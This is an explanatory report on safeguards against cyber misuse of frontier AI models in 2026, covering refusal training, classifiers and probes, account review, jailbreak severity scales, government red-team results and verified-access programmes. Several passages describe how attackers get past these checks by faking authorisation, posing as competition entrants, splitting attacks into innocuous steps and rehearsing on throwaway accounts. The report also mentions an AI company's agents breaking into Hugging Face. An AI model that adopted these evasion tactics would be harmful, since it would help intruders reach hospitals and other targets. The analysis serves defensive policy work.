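In the hospital case, the agent finds the unpatched login system and then sends the model a request for a working exploit. The operator's software passes this request to the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the checks below for their 2026 models, although neither uses exactly this combination.

The model itself may refuse a harmful request, because its developer has trained it on such requests and suitable responses to them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. These tests are much harder than ordinary traffic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests were aimed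 at earlier models, which probably exaggerates the improvement. GPT-6 Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the jailbreak requests, and an attacker can keep trying.

Refusal training is also vulnerable to lies. If the criminal claims that the hospital has ordered a security test, the model usually cannot check. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than another recent model, Claude Opus 5. GTG-1002 had used this kind of lie a year earlier.

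If the model does not refuse a request, classifiers may still block its answer. They check both the request and the answer, since a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous reply. OpenAI does this in two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether the conversation relates to cybersecurity or to biological and chemical risks. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI has trained to reason about safety identifies what kind of threat, if any, the answer poses, and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

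A third check uses the model's activations, the large arrays of numbers it produces as it composes an answer. A small classifier called a probe looks for activation patterns that tend to come before harmful content. When one of OpenAI's probes detects such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. In principle, a probe can catch a request whose wording gets past the other classifiers, because the model has to work out what the user wants in order to help. OpenAI has to train new probes for each model and uses them only where it considers the risk higher.

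If the exploit gets through anyway, the developer can still find it later by reviewing stored conversations. This review can use slower methods and more of the account's history than a check made while the customer waits. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. It can then add monitoring, block more of the account's requests, suspend or ban the account, or invite the user to apply for verified access, which gives fewer restrictions to people who prove their identity and purpose.

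In the hospital case, the account belongs to the operator, so a ban would also cut off the operator's honest customers. OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier to each end user's requests so that it can act against one person. That works only if the operator uses the feature and the criminal can't sign up again under another name.

Finally, the developer can warn others, as Anthropic did after it caught GTG-1002. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised to notify the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. A warning may help the hospital more than the ban does, because the intruder may already have the hospital's passwords by the time of the ban.

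Google's methods are broadly similar. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs worked much less well on long inputs than on short ones, a serious weakness because an agent's record of its work can run to hundreds of pages. The researchers developed designs that handled long inputs better, and found that combining probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for the money. Google has since used such probes in Gemini.

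Google has encountered the same kind of deception as Anthropic. In November 2025, its threat intelligence team described a user it linked to China who, after Gemini refused a request, posed as a contestant in a hacking competition and then got help. Google disabled the accounts it found and used the case to strengthen both the model and its classifiers.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most visibly in how they handle doubtful requests. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, which it released for general use in June 2026, the company tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal standard, which rules out most dual-use work, and applies it to accounts it considers higher risk.

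### Four kinds of request, and a margin for error

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. It divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until they pay | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit during an authorised test of a company's network | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known defenders |
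| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public internet | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Installing patches, or studying a network's logs after a break-in | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. Defenders also routinely do a few of these, such as evading security software, but Anthropic judged the possible harm too great. High-risk dual-use work is harder to classify because its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier with access only to the text of a conversation can't establish either.

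Finding vulnerabilities falls into more than one risk category. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, since defenders benefit from fixing them, but to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 or a top human expert could discover. A request can move from high risk to low risk because a competitor releases a better model, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed. By September, Anthropic had relaxed the rule, and Fable 5.1 allows every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

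Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between what they should allow and what they should block. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but produces more false positives, which are harmless requests flagged as harmful. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any of its earlier models.

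A wide safety margin also means that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers gains little. Anthropic distinguishes three grades of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets the user only into the margin, where the newly available help is unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of harmful help, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it.

Anthropic had to widen its blocks again after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Its new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8, so users whose harmless requests are flagged get a weaker answer instead of none. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks that trigger the classifiers,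 according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Fable 5.1's blocks are also broad, but Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless requests when malicious ones are rare. Suppose a developer receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 950 malicious requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so only 4.5% of the flagged requests are malicious.

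This is called the base-rate problem because the result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If *p* is the malicious share of all requests, *d* the share of malicious requests caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the malicious share of flagged requests is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With the same classifier, about one request in 49 would have to be malicious for half the flags to be correct.

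A wider safety margin makes the proportion worse. The table compares the first classifier with a stricter one, and with the first classifier followed by a second, equally accurate check. All the numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Malicious requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Malicious share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 8% | 990 | 79,920 | 1.2% |
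| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2%, then a second check as good as the first | About 900 | About 400 | 69% |

The stricter setting catches 40 more malicious requests but raises 59,940 more false alarms, or about 1,500 for each additional request caught. That might be worth it if one of the 40 would have shut down a power grid and a false alarm only made an answer slightly worse. The same setting would be absurd if every flag led to a ban. A developer can therefore justify blocking a request on weak evidence but needs much better evidence to close an account.

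OpenAI's two-stage design is appealing because the second check removes 98% of the false alarms, although it misses about 50 malicious requests that the first stage caught. The second check is slower, but it examines only about 2% of the traffic. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same innocent phrases or miss requests disguised in the same way, the real gain is smaller.

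Treating some accounts more strictly than others also helps. Suppose the developer uses earlier behaviour to identify a group of accounts in which one request in ten is malicious. If the classifier that wrongly flags 8% of harmless requests were applied to that group, 58% of the requests it flagged would be malicious, compared with 1.2% across all users. This is a good argument for OpenAI's stricter standard for higher-risk accounts, provided the company chooses the accounts well.

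False-positive rates can be very low when the forbidden subject is narrow. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that a two-stage system designed to block help with chemical and biological weapons refused only about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Cybersecurity is harder for a classifier because far more people have legitimate reasons to ask about exploits than about nerve agents.

### Attacks in small pieces

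The 95% in these examples is much too high for an attack split into small jobs, as GTG-1002's was. The theft from the hospital could consist almost entirely of requests that an administrator might make, such as testing whether a password still works. OpenAI lists this danger among the threats it plans for, because a user can combine permitted steps across conversations, accounts and products into something harmful.

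An attacker has to get many steps past the developer's monitoring. If an attack took 20 steps and each had only a 10% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag would be about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

The steps are probably not independent, because whatever gets one past the classifier will often help with the next. They may share a cover story, or all be of a kind the classifier misses. In the extreme case, if all 20 steps pass or fail together, the chance of a flag is 10%, the same as for a single step. Attackers can also rehearse on throwaway accounts and drop whatever draws attention. If that reduced the chance of a flag to 1% per step, only 18% of attacks would be flagged even if the steps were independent. However, a developer that watches an account more closely after its first flag is more likely to catch each later step.

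A single flag is also weak evidence about the user. If each request from an honest tester has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, a tester who makes 20 requests has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for three flags before acting would reduce that risk to 0.7%, but the developer would then catch only 32% of the attacks in the example, even if each step were flagged independently of the others.

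Judging the whole sequence is better than counting flags because, as Irregular argued about GTG-1002, the evidence of an attack lies in the sequence. The full record can also contain evidence of innocence, such as a signed testing agreement or a final report to the hospital, although an attacker can forge the agreement.

The developer can judge the whole sequence only if it stores conversations for long enough and knows which ones belong together. OpenAI says it has given its monitors more context for high-risk users. It has a separate system for catching unauthorised actions by the model itself, but some requests from customers' software arrive without an identifier that links them to earlier ones. The system can check each of these requests but can't join them into one record or automatically pause the work. OpenAI also promises some customers that it will not retain their data, which protects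 confidential business information but limits what anyone can review later.

### What government testers found

Developers' own tests don't establish how well these safeguards withstand a skilled attacker from outside the company. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested them.

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the UK institute tested the final launch version of Fable 5 and, within a few hours, had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, the institute's staff had extended the jailbreak so that the model would carry out several malicious steps with tools. They did not get it to complete a long malicious task from beginning to end.

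That result gives some support to layered safeguards, since a real intrusion needs many steps and the testers were less successful as the tasks grew longer. But the testers had only two days, while a state hacking group could spend months on the problem. The institute described these as "interim results from a compressed testing window". Another tester, Trajectory Labs, used an older Claude model with an early version of Fable's safeguards and exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days of repeated attempts.

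CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic added the new classifier. According to Anthropic, the agency's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published no success rates or testing times with this verdict, so it is hard to compare with the British result.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives more detail on how the two institutes tested the company's earlier classifiers, which were built mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The testers received several versions of Anthropic's models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy version and then adapt it to harder ones. They also had internal documents about the safeguards and, unlike ordinary attackers, could see the classifiers' scores as they worked.

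With this help, the testers found several universal jailbreaks. One hid harmful conversations so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just fixing the one weakness. The testers also built a program that automatically improved a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. This suggests that a shortage of skilled labour will not limit attackers for long, although developers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra's safeguards used computing equivalent to running a single A100, a type of AI chip, for about 200,000 hours. OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it introduced measures against them. Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

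In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But experts needed more than seven hours to find one for biological misuse in one model, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. In September 2025 CAISI sent openly malicious requests, combined with a common jailbreak, to American models and to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the results still show that safeguards vary widely and that a developer's effort can make attacks much harder.

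The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly concludes that the line between allowed and blocked requests will remain exploitable, but that good defences can make exploiting it as difficult as possible. It is harder to know how well a particular model's safeguards work, because outside testers often need the developer's permission. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026.

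### How serious is a jailbreak?

If every model can be jailbroken, developers and governments need a way to distinguish minor jailbreaks from serious ones. Software security has long had a common scale for the severity of vulnerabilities, but AI has no equivalent. Anthropic has drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

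The score is the sum of four ratings:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Help that speeds up experts scores higher than help that is useful only to beginners.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
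- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in very common software. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a simple attack that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

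Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's rating can change as other tools improve. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used by a huge number of programs, and it let outsiders run commands on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month, when it assumes no other tool could. The jailbreak would help attackers a great deal and would rate as severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the rating would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

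This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, since a developer gains little by blocking help that attackers can get from a free scanner. But the comparison also includes other companies' AI models. If several developers leave the same dangerous ability poorly protected, each can cite the others' models to rate a jailbreak of its own as adding little. Because the scale measures what one jailbreak adds, it could miss a growing danger to which all of them contribute.

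Anthropic also has an interest in how such a scale works. When it investigated the jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers, it tried eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. By the draft's logic, the jailbreak added little or nothing, although the US government had considered it serious enough to restrict the model.

OpenAI rates jailbreaks differently, first by how much forbidden help they unlock and then by how much they damage the model's performance, since a trick that gets past the safeguards can also make the model worse at the task. OpenAI says it is working with others in the industry on a common rating system. Until they agree on one, a jailbreak that one company rates "critical" may not be critical at another. Anthropic's September report that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 left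 open how many less severe ones it knew of.

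## The case for limiting who gets the most capable models

A criminal attacking a hospital and a security tester hired by that hospital may send a model the same request for a working exploit, and a classifier can't tell them apart from the text alone. Supporters of limited access want developers to find out who users are and what they have permission to do, and set restrictions to match.

Developers limit who gets a model in two ways, verified access and staged release. In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and to others later, until it reaches the general public. Verified access can last as long as the model is on sale.

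OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the company's models answered the same request at different levels of access. A user with an ordinary account who asked for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw got a refusal, while a verified user got working code. The verified user still got a refusal when asking to run the exploit against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for closely vetted users, prepared that attack and tried it on a test system. Nothing in the request showed that the user owned the live system, so OpenAI was relying on what it knew about the account.

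However, proof of identity doesn't show that a user has permission to test a system. A passport and a company registration can show that someone is a professional tester, but not that a particular hospital currently has them under contract. Developers mostly rely on users to promise that they have permission. That promise means more from a verified user than from an anonymous one, because the developer already has a name to give investigators if the user breaks it.

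Vetting also makes blocking less useful. In the earlier invented example, one request in 1,000 was malicious, and the classifier raised about 21 false alarms for each malicious request it caught. If vetting reduced the malicious share to one in 100,000, the same classifier would raise about 2,100 for each one it caught. Blocking vetted users as strictly as everyone else would therefore obstruct a lot of honest work and prevent very little crime. But a criminal who passes vetting gets far more help than an ordinary user, so the developer still has to monitor vetted users.

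### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised its access schemes under the name Cyber Verification Program. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work". The earlier programme relaxed those safeguards at a single level and only on the Opus and Sonnet models. The new one has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, the company's most capable family of models for cyber work. The table summarises the conditions in Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team attacks its own organisation or a client, with permission, to find weaknesses.

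| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
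| Evidence | Proof of identity, or of the business; a description of the work | The same, plus proof of an established red team or testing business | Authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Account security | Login with a second proof of identity; access keys that change at least weekly | Login that resists phishing, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus a single company login and managed devices with malware protection |
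| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The access keys in the table are codes that let a customer's software use the model. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

A higher tier permits riskier work with the same models. Red Team Access, for example, covers much of the high-risk dual-use work that Anthropic blocks for the public. Every tier prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service until it fails, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The ban on stated malicious purposes affects only people who admit what they are doing. The other bans are more useful because they rule out some of the most harmful acts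 even for a user who claims to have permission.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It doesn't expect most operators of power grids or water systems to need this tier, since most do defensive work that the lowest tier covers. The company can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. To detect such activity, it normally requires participants to let it retain their data, and people may review conversations that its automated systems flag.

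Approval at first covers only work on the applicant's own systems and independent searches for flaws that the finder reports to the software's owner. A company needs separate approval to use the model for customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. The operator in the hospital case sold such a product, so it would have broken the programme's terms by offering the criminal a Claude model with reduced safeguards.

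### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a six-person firm tests the networks of hospitals and local councils. Its testers can use Claude to review code, but the classifiers block them when they try to confirm that a flaw is exploitable, so they want Red Team Access.

The firm first has to move to an eligible business account, because Anthropic's cheaper Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. An administrator then submits one application for the whole firm, with its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

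A well-known testing firm could then qualify with one piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. This firm has no such evidence, so it must meet every requirement on a longer list. Its business registration must be at least a year old, it must have public information about its testing services, and at least two of its testers must hold certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a redacted contract, a redacted test report or a client's reference from the past 12 months.

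The firm must also attest that it has the security controls in the table. Most of these are already routine for a large bank, but a six-person firm may have to buy company laptops, change how its staff log in and pay for background checks. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though reviews are taking longer because of high demand. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access can use that while it waits.

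Approval would still not let the firm use the model for client work, which is its whole business. For that, it has to apply again to offer a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The second application takes about another week and requires a security contact and the name of a company officer who signs off. An administrator then has to turn on access for the testers, and the model may still occasionally refuse approved work.

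A firm that prepared its paperwork well could be working for clients about three weeks after applying if Anthropic met its targets. That seems a reasonable wait for access to a tool that can write exploits. The rules are harsher on a firm that opened six months ago or an experienced tester who works alone, because neither can get Red Team Access through the route for small firms, however skilled they are.

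These checks would stop a criminal who wants access immediately, but they would be less of an obstacle to a state that has months to prepare and can work through real companies, as US prosecutors say China did with i-Soon. Such a contractor could genuinely have a long-standing business registration, qualified testers and satisfied clients.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI now runs its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as part of a set of security products named Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and individuals over 18 can apply for it. Daybreak Red, for advanced work such as developing exploits, is open only to businesses, with a few exceptions.

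Anthropic offers its strongest models in every tier and varies the permitted work, whereas OpenAI also varies the models. In its current guidance, OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on older models for Blue users but keeps the standard ones on GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest general model. Users need Red access to get fewer refusals from that model. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released in November 2026, requires separate approval in addition to Red access.

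The Blue and Red access tiers differ greatly. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue is therefore little help to a professional whose job consists of such tasks, and an independent tester can't normally apply for a higher tier.

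The procedure otherwise resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how Persona, an identity-verification company, checks the business before OpenAI does its own review. Red customers must use a single company login, and software that uses GPT-6 Cyber can normally connect only from approved network addresses. Since September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login. OpenAI doesn't let members pass their access on to customers and sends companies that want to serve others to a separate partner programme.

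OpenAI is less specific than Anthropic about what evidence an applicant needs. It considers identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few approvals, but it also favours a company with millions of customers over a clinic that only wants to protect itself.

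Google started its equivalent, the Fairwind Program, in September 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners. Google has used it to release models in stages. Trusted defenders received Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber safeguards, with developers, businesses and consumers to follow later, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar release for Gemini 4 Carbon.

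### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set the pattern for these staged releases on 7 April 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing. It had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and turning them into exploits. It gave about 50 organisations access to the model for defensive work instead of selling it to everyone. Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026) named Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google and Nvidia among them, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

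Limiting access was meant to give defenders a head start. Companies that write widely used software would search it for flaws and repair them before attackers had a model as good. Starting with a few large suppliers made sense because one repair to an operating system can protect everyone who installs it, including a hospital that has never heard of Glasswing.

Anthropic gave another reason in June, when it admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model to the public. The company also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without such safeguards. A staged release could not prevent that, but it would give defenders time to prepare.

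Anthropic widened access in several steps:

- **June.** It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if someone successfully attacked it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strict cyber safeguards.
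- **August.** It began to offer the abilities of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users of these products receive a particular result, such as a suggested patch, and can't prompt the model to write an exploit.
- **October.** It opened Mythos 5.1 to all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program and moved the existing Glasswing members into the top one.

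The August step is a promising compromise between giving someone the model and giving them nothing. A company that wants to repair its own code often doesn't need to direct the model, but the products are less useful to a penetration tester, who has to try things that nobody planned for.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic figures reported by Reuters and carried in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

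The forecast about rivals also looks reasonable. By early November, OpenAI and Google both had models that they considered too risky to release without restrictions. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, which runs many of the world's servers. Both companies chose to give vetted defenders access first, so the head start lasted somewhat longer than it would have if either had released its model freely, but Anthropic can't count on every developer to do the same.

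### Who decides, and who is left out

Under these schemes, a few American companies decide who may defend themselves with the best available tools. These companies also sell the tools and compete with some of the applicants. Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days, but its guide describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI tells customers that even a purchase or contract does not guarantee access.

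The companies can reply that somebody has to choose who gets access, since giving everyone an unrestricted model would mean giving it to criminals too. They also say they want to choose as many people as possible. OpenAI has argued that advanced defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". The companies' power to choose is easier to accept when they publish their criteria, and Anthropic's detailed list is better in this respect than a general promise to consider trust and risk. An independent appeals process would be better still, and would cost little compared with the models.

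Small defenders have more reason to complain. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no such budgets. The independent maintainers of these projects then have to deal with everything that other people's models discover. O'Shei accepts restricting the model as a practical response and welcomes the head start, but thinks everyone else must still prepare for similar models to become widely available.

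This objection applies more to GPT-6 Cyber, which individuals can't apply for, than to Anthropic's current programme. An unpaid maintainer can apply for Defense Access and should hear back within two days. Anthropic also offers open-source projects free security scans, and has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure them. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, and its intended recipients include local governments, community banks and non-profits. This funding pays for use of the models, but not for the time maintainers must spend reading the reports and deciding whether each suggested repair is safe.

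Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 partners, or at most one for every thousand of those defenders. After launching its tiers, OpenAI acknowledged that too many defenders still lacked access to models that could help them.

Foreign defenders depend on decisions made in the United States, though some are part of Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* lists countries where, according to the Financial Times, new partners are based. The countries are mostly American allies in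 Europe and the Pacific, plus India, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

Anthropic says that most of these partners supply critical infrastructure to many other countries, and that it intends to expand much further. A hospital in Kenya benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but this does not help with software that only Kenyan hospitals use, or with mistakes in how the hospital's own network is set up. The US government also takes part in the review if a foreign bank wants Specialized Access to test a payment system. Its interest in who gets a powerful hacking tool is understandable, but other countries may be reluctant to let the US learn which of their systems need testing.

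### Privacy and insiders

Verified users give up some privacy in return for fewer refusals. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance of their work. The resulting records can be extremely sensitive. If the six-person firm tests a hospital, its conversations with Claude may describe every way into the hospital's network, including some that nobody has closed yet, and a thief could use them to attack the hospital.

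Anthropic needs some record because it has relaxed the blocks that would otherwise stop misuse, and it can't recognise an attack split into small pieces if it deletes each piece. It allows some organisations to use the programme without data retention, but only for work on their own systems, so the exception wouldn't cover the hospital's test. It is also preparing a system that will let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control, which would reduce the danger of storing everybody's security weaknesses in one place. Until that system is available, the testing firm should tell its clients where the details of their networks will go.

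Vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee that everyone who works there is honest. An employee might misuse the model for money, revenge or a foreign government, and a thief with stolen access keys would look much like an employee. Anthropic's background checks and limits on users address this problem. In the upper two tiers, a company can add only members of the team it named in its application.

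Even if each user is very unlikely to misuse a model, the chance that at least one will do so grows with the number of users. If 200 organisations each filled all 25 places in the top tier, 5,000 people would have the least restricted access. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer would limit the number of users even at companies it trusts, and continue to monitor them.

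Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group in a private online forum had breached Glasswing's limits on the day Anthropic announced the project, gaining unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's source, who supported the account with screenshots and a demonstration, said the group had used the model regularly since then, but not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

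There is no public sign that this group harmed anyone, but that was because of the group's choices, not the access limits. State hackers would have had good reason to use the model secretly rather than tell a journalist. Limited release is still useful, since a handful of unauthorised users is far less dangerous than millions. But defenders should not assume that only the partners on a developer's published list have access to a model.

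## The case for government rules on testing, releasing and withdrawing models

Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview, but it could not stop a rival from releasing an equally capable model to everyone. Supporters of government rules argue that every careful developer has this problem, and that only a government can make all developers delay a release. They reason that a company that spends longer on testing loses customers to one that doesn't, while most of the damage from a misused model falls on people who have no dealings with either company.

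Suppose two developers have similar models ready, and each could spend another month testing its safeguards. A developer that waits alone loses $200 million in sales to the other. If both wait, customers have no similar model to buy instead, and each developer loses only $20 million. Each developer's extra month of testing prevents $100 million of damage to hospitals and other victims, who can rarely make a developer pay. Each developer therefore does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does. A rule that made both wait would cost them $40 million together and spare the public $200 million. These figures are invented, and the sums would change if courts made developers pay for the damage.

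Some evidence suggests that competition does have this effect. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, blames a race between developers "whose costs are borne by the American people". Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. It has an interest in this, since it already does much of the testing that such rules would require of its rivals.

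### From capability test to withdrawal

Model governance starts with measuring what a new model can do. Testers switch off as many safeguards as they can, because attackers may get past them, and test the model on hacking exercises such as finding a flaw in a program, writing an exploit or moving through a simulated company network. The results are a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because someone with better scaffolding may later get more out of it.

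Test results are hard to act on without a threshold, which is a level of ability at which stricter rules apply, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help. It is best to set the threshold before testing, because a company with a finished model and a launch date can easily persuade itself that a worrying result doesn't matter.

If a model crosses the threshold, testers try to jailbreak its safeguards and record how long this takes and what the model will then do. The developer or a regulator, depending on the law, then decides whether to release the model to everyone, to vetted users or to nobody.

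After release, the developer reports serious incidents, and whoever has the authority can restrict or withdraw the model. The US government tested this power in June 2026. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

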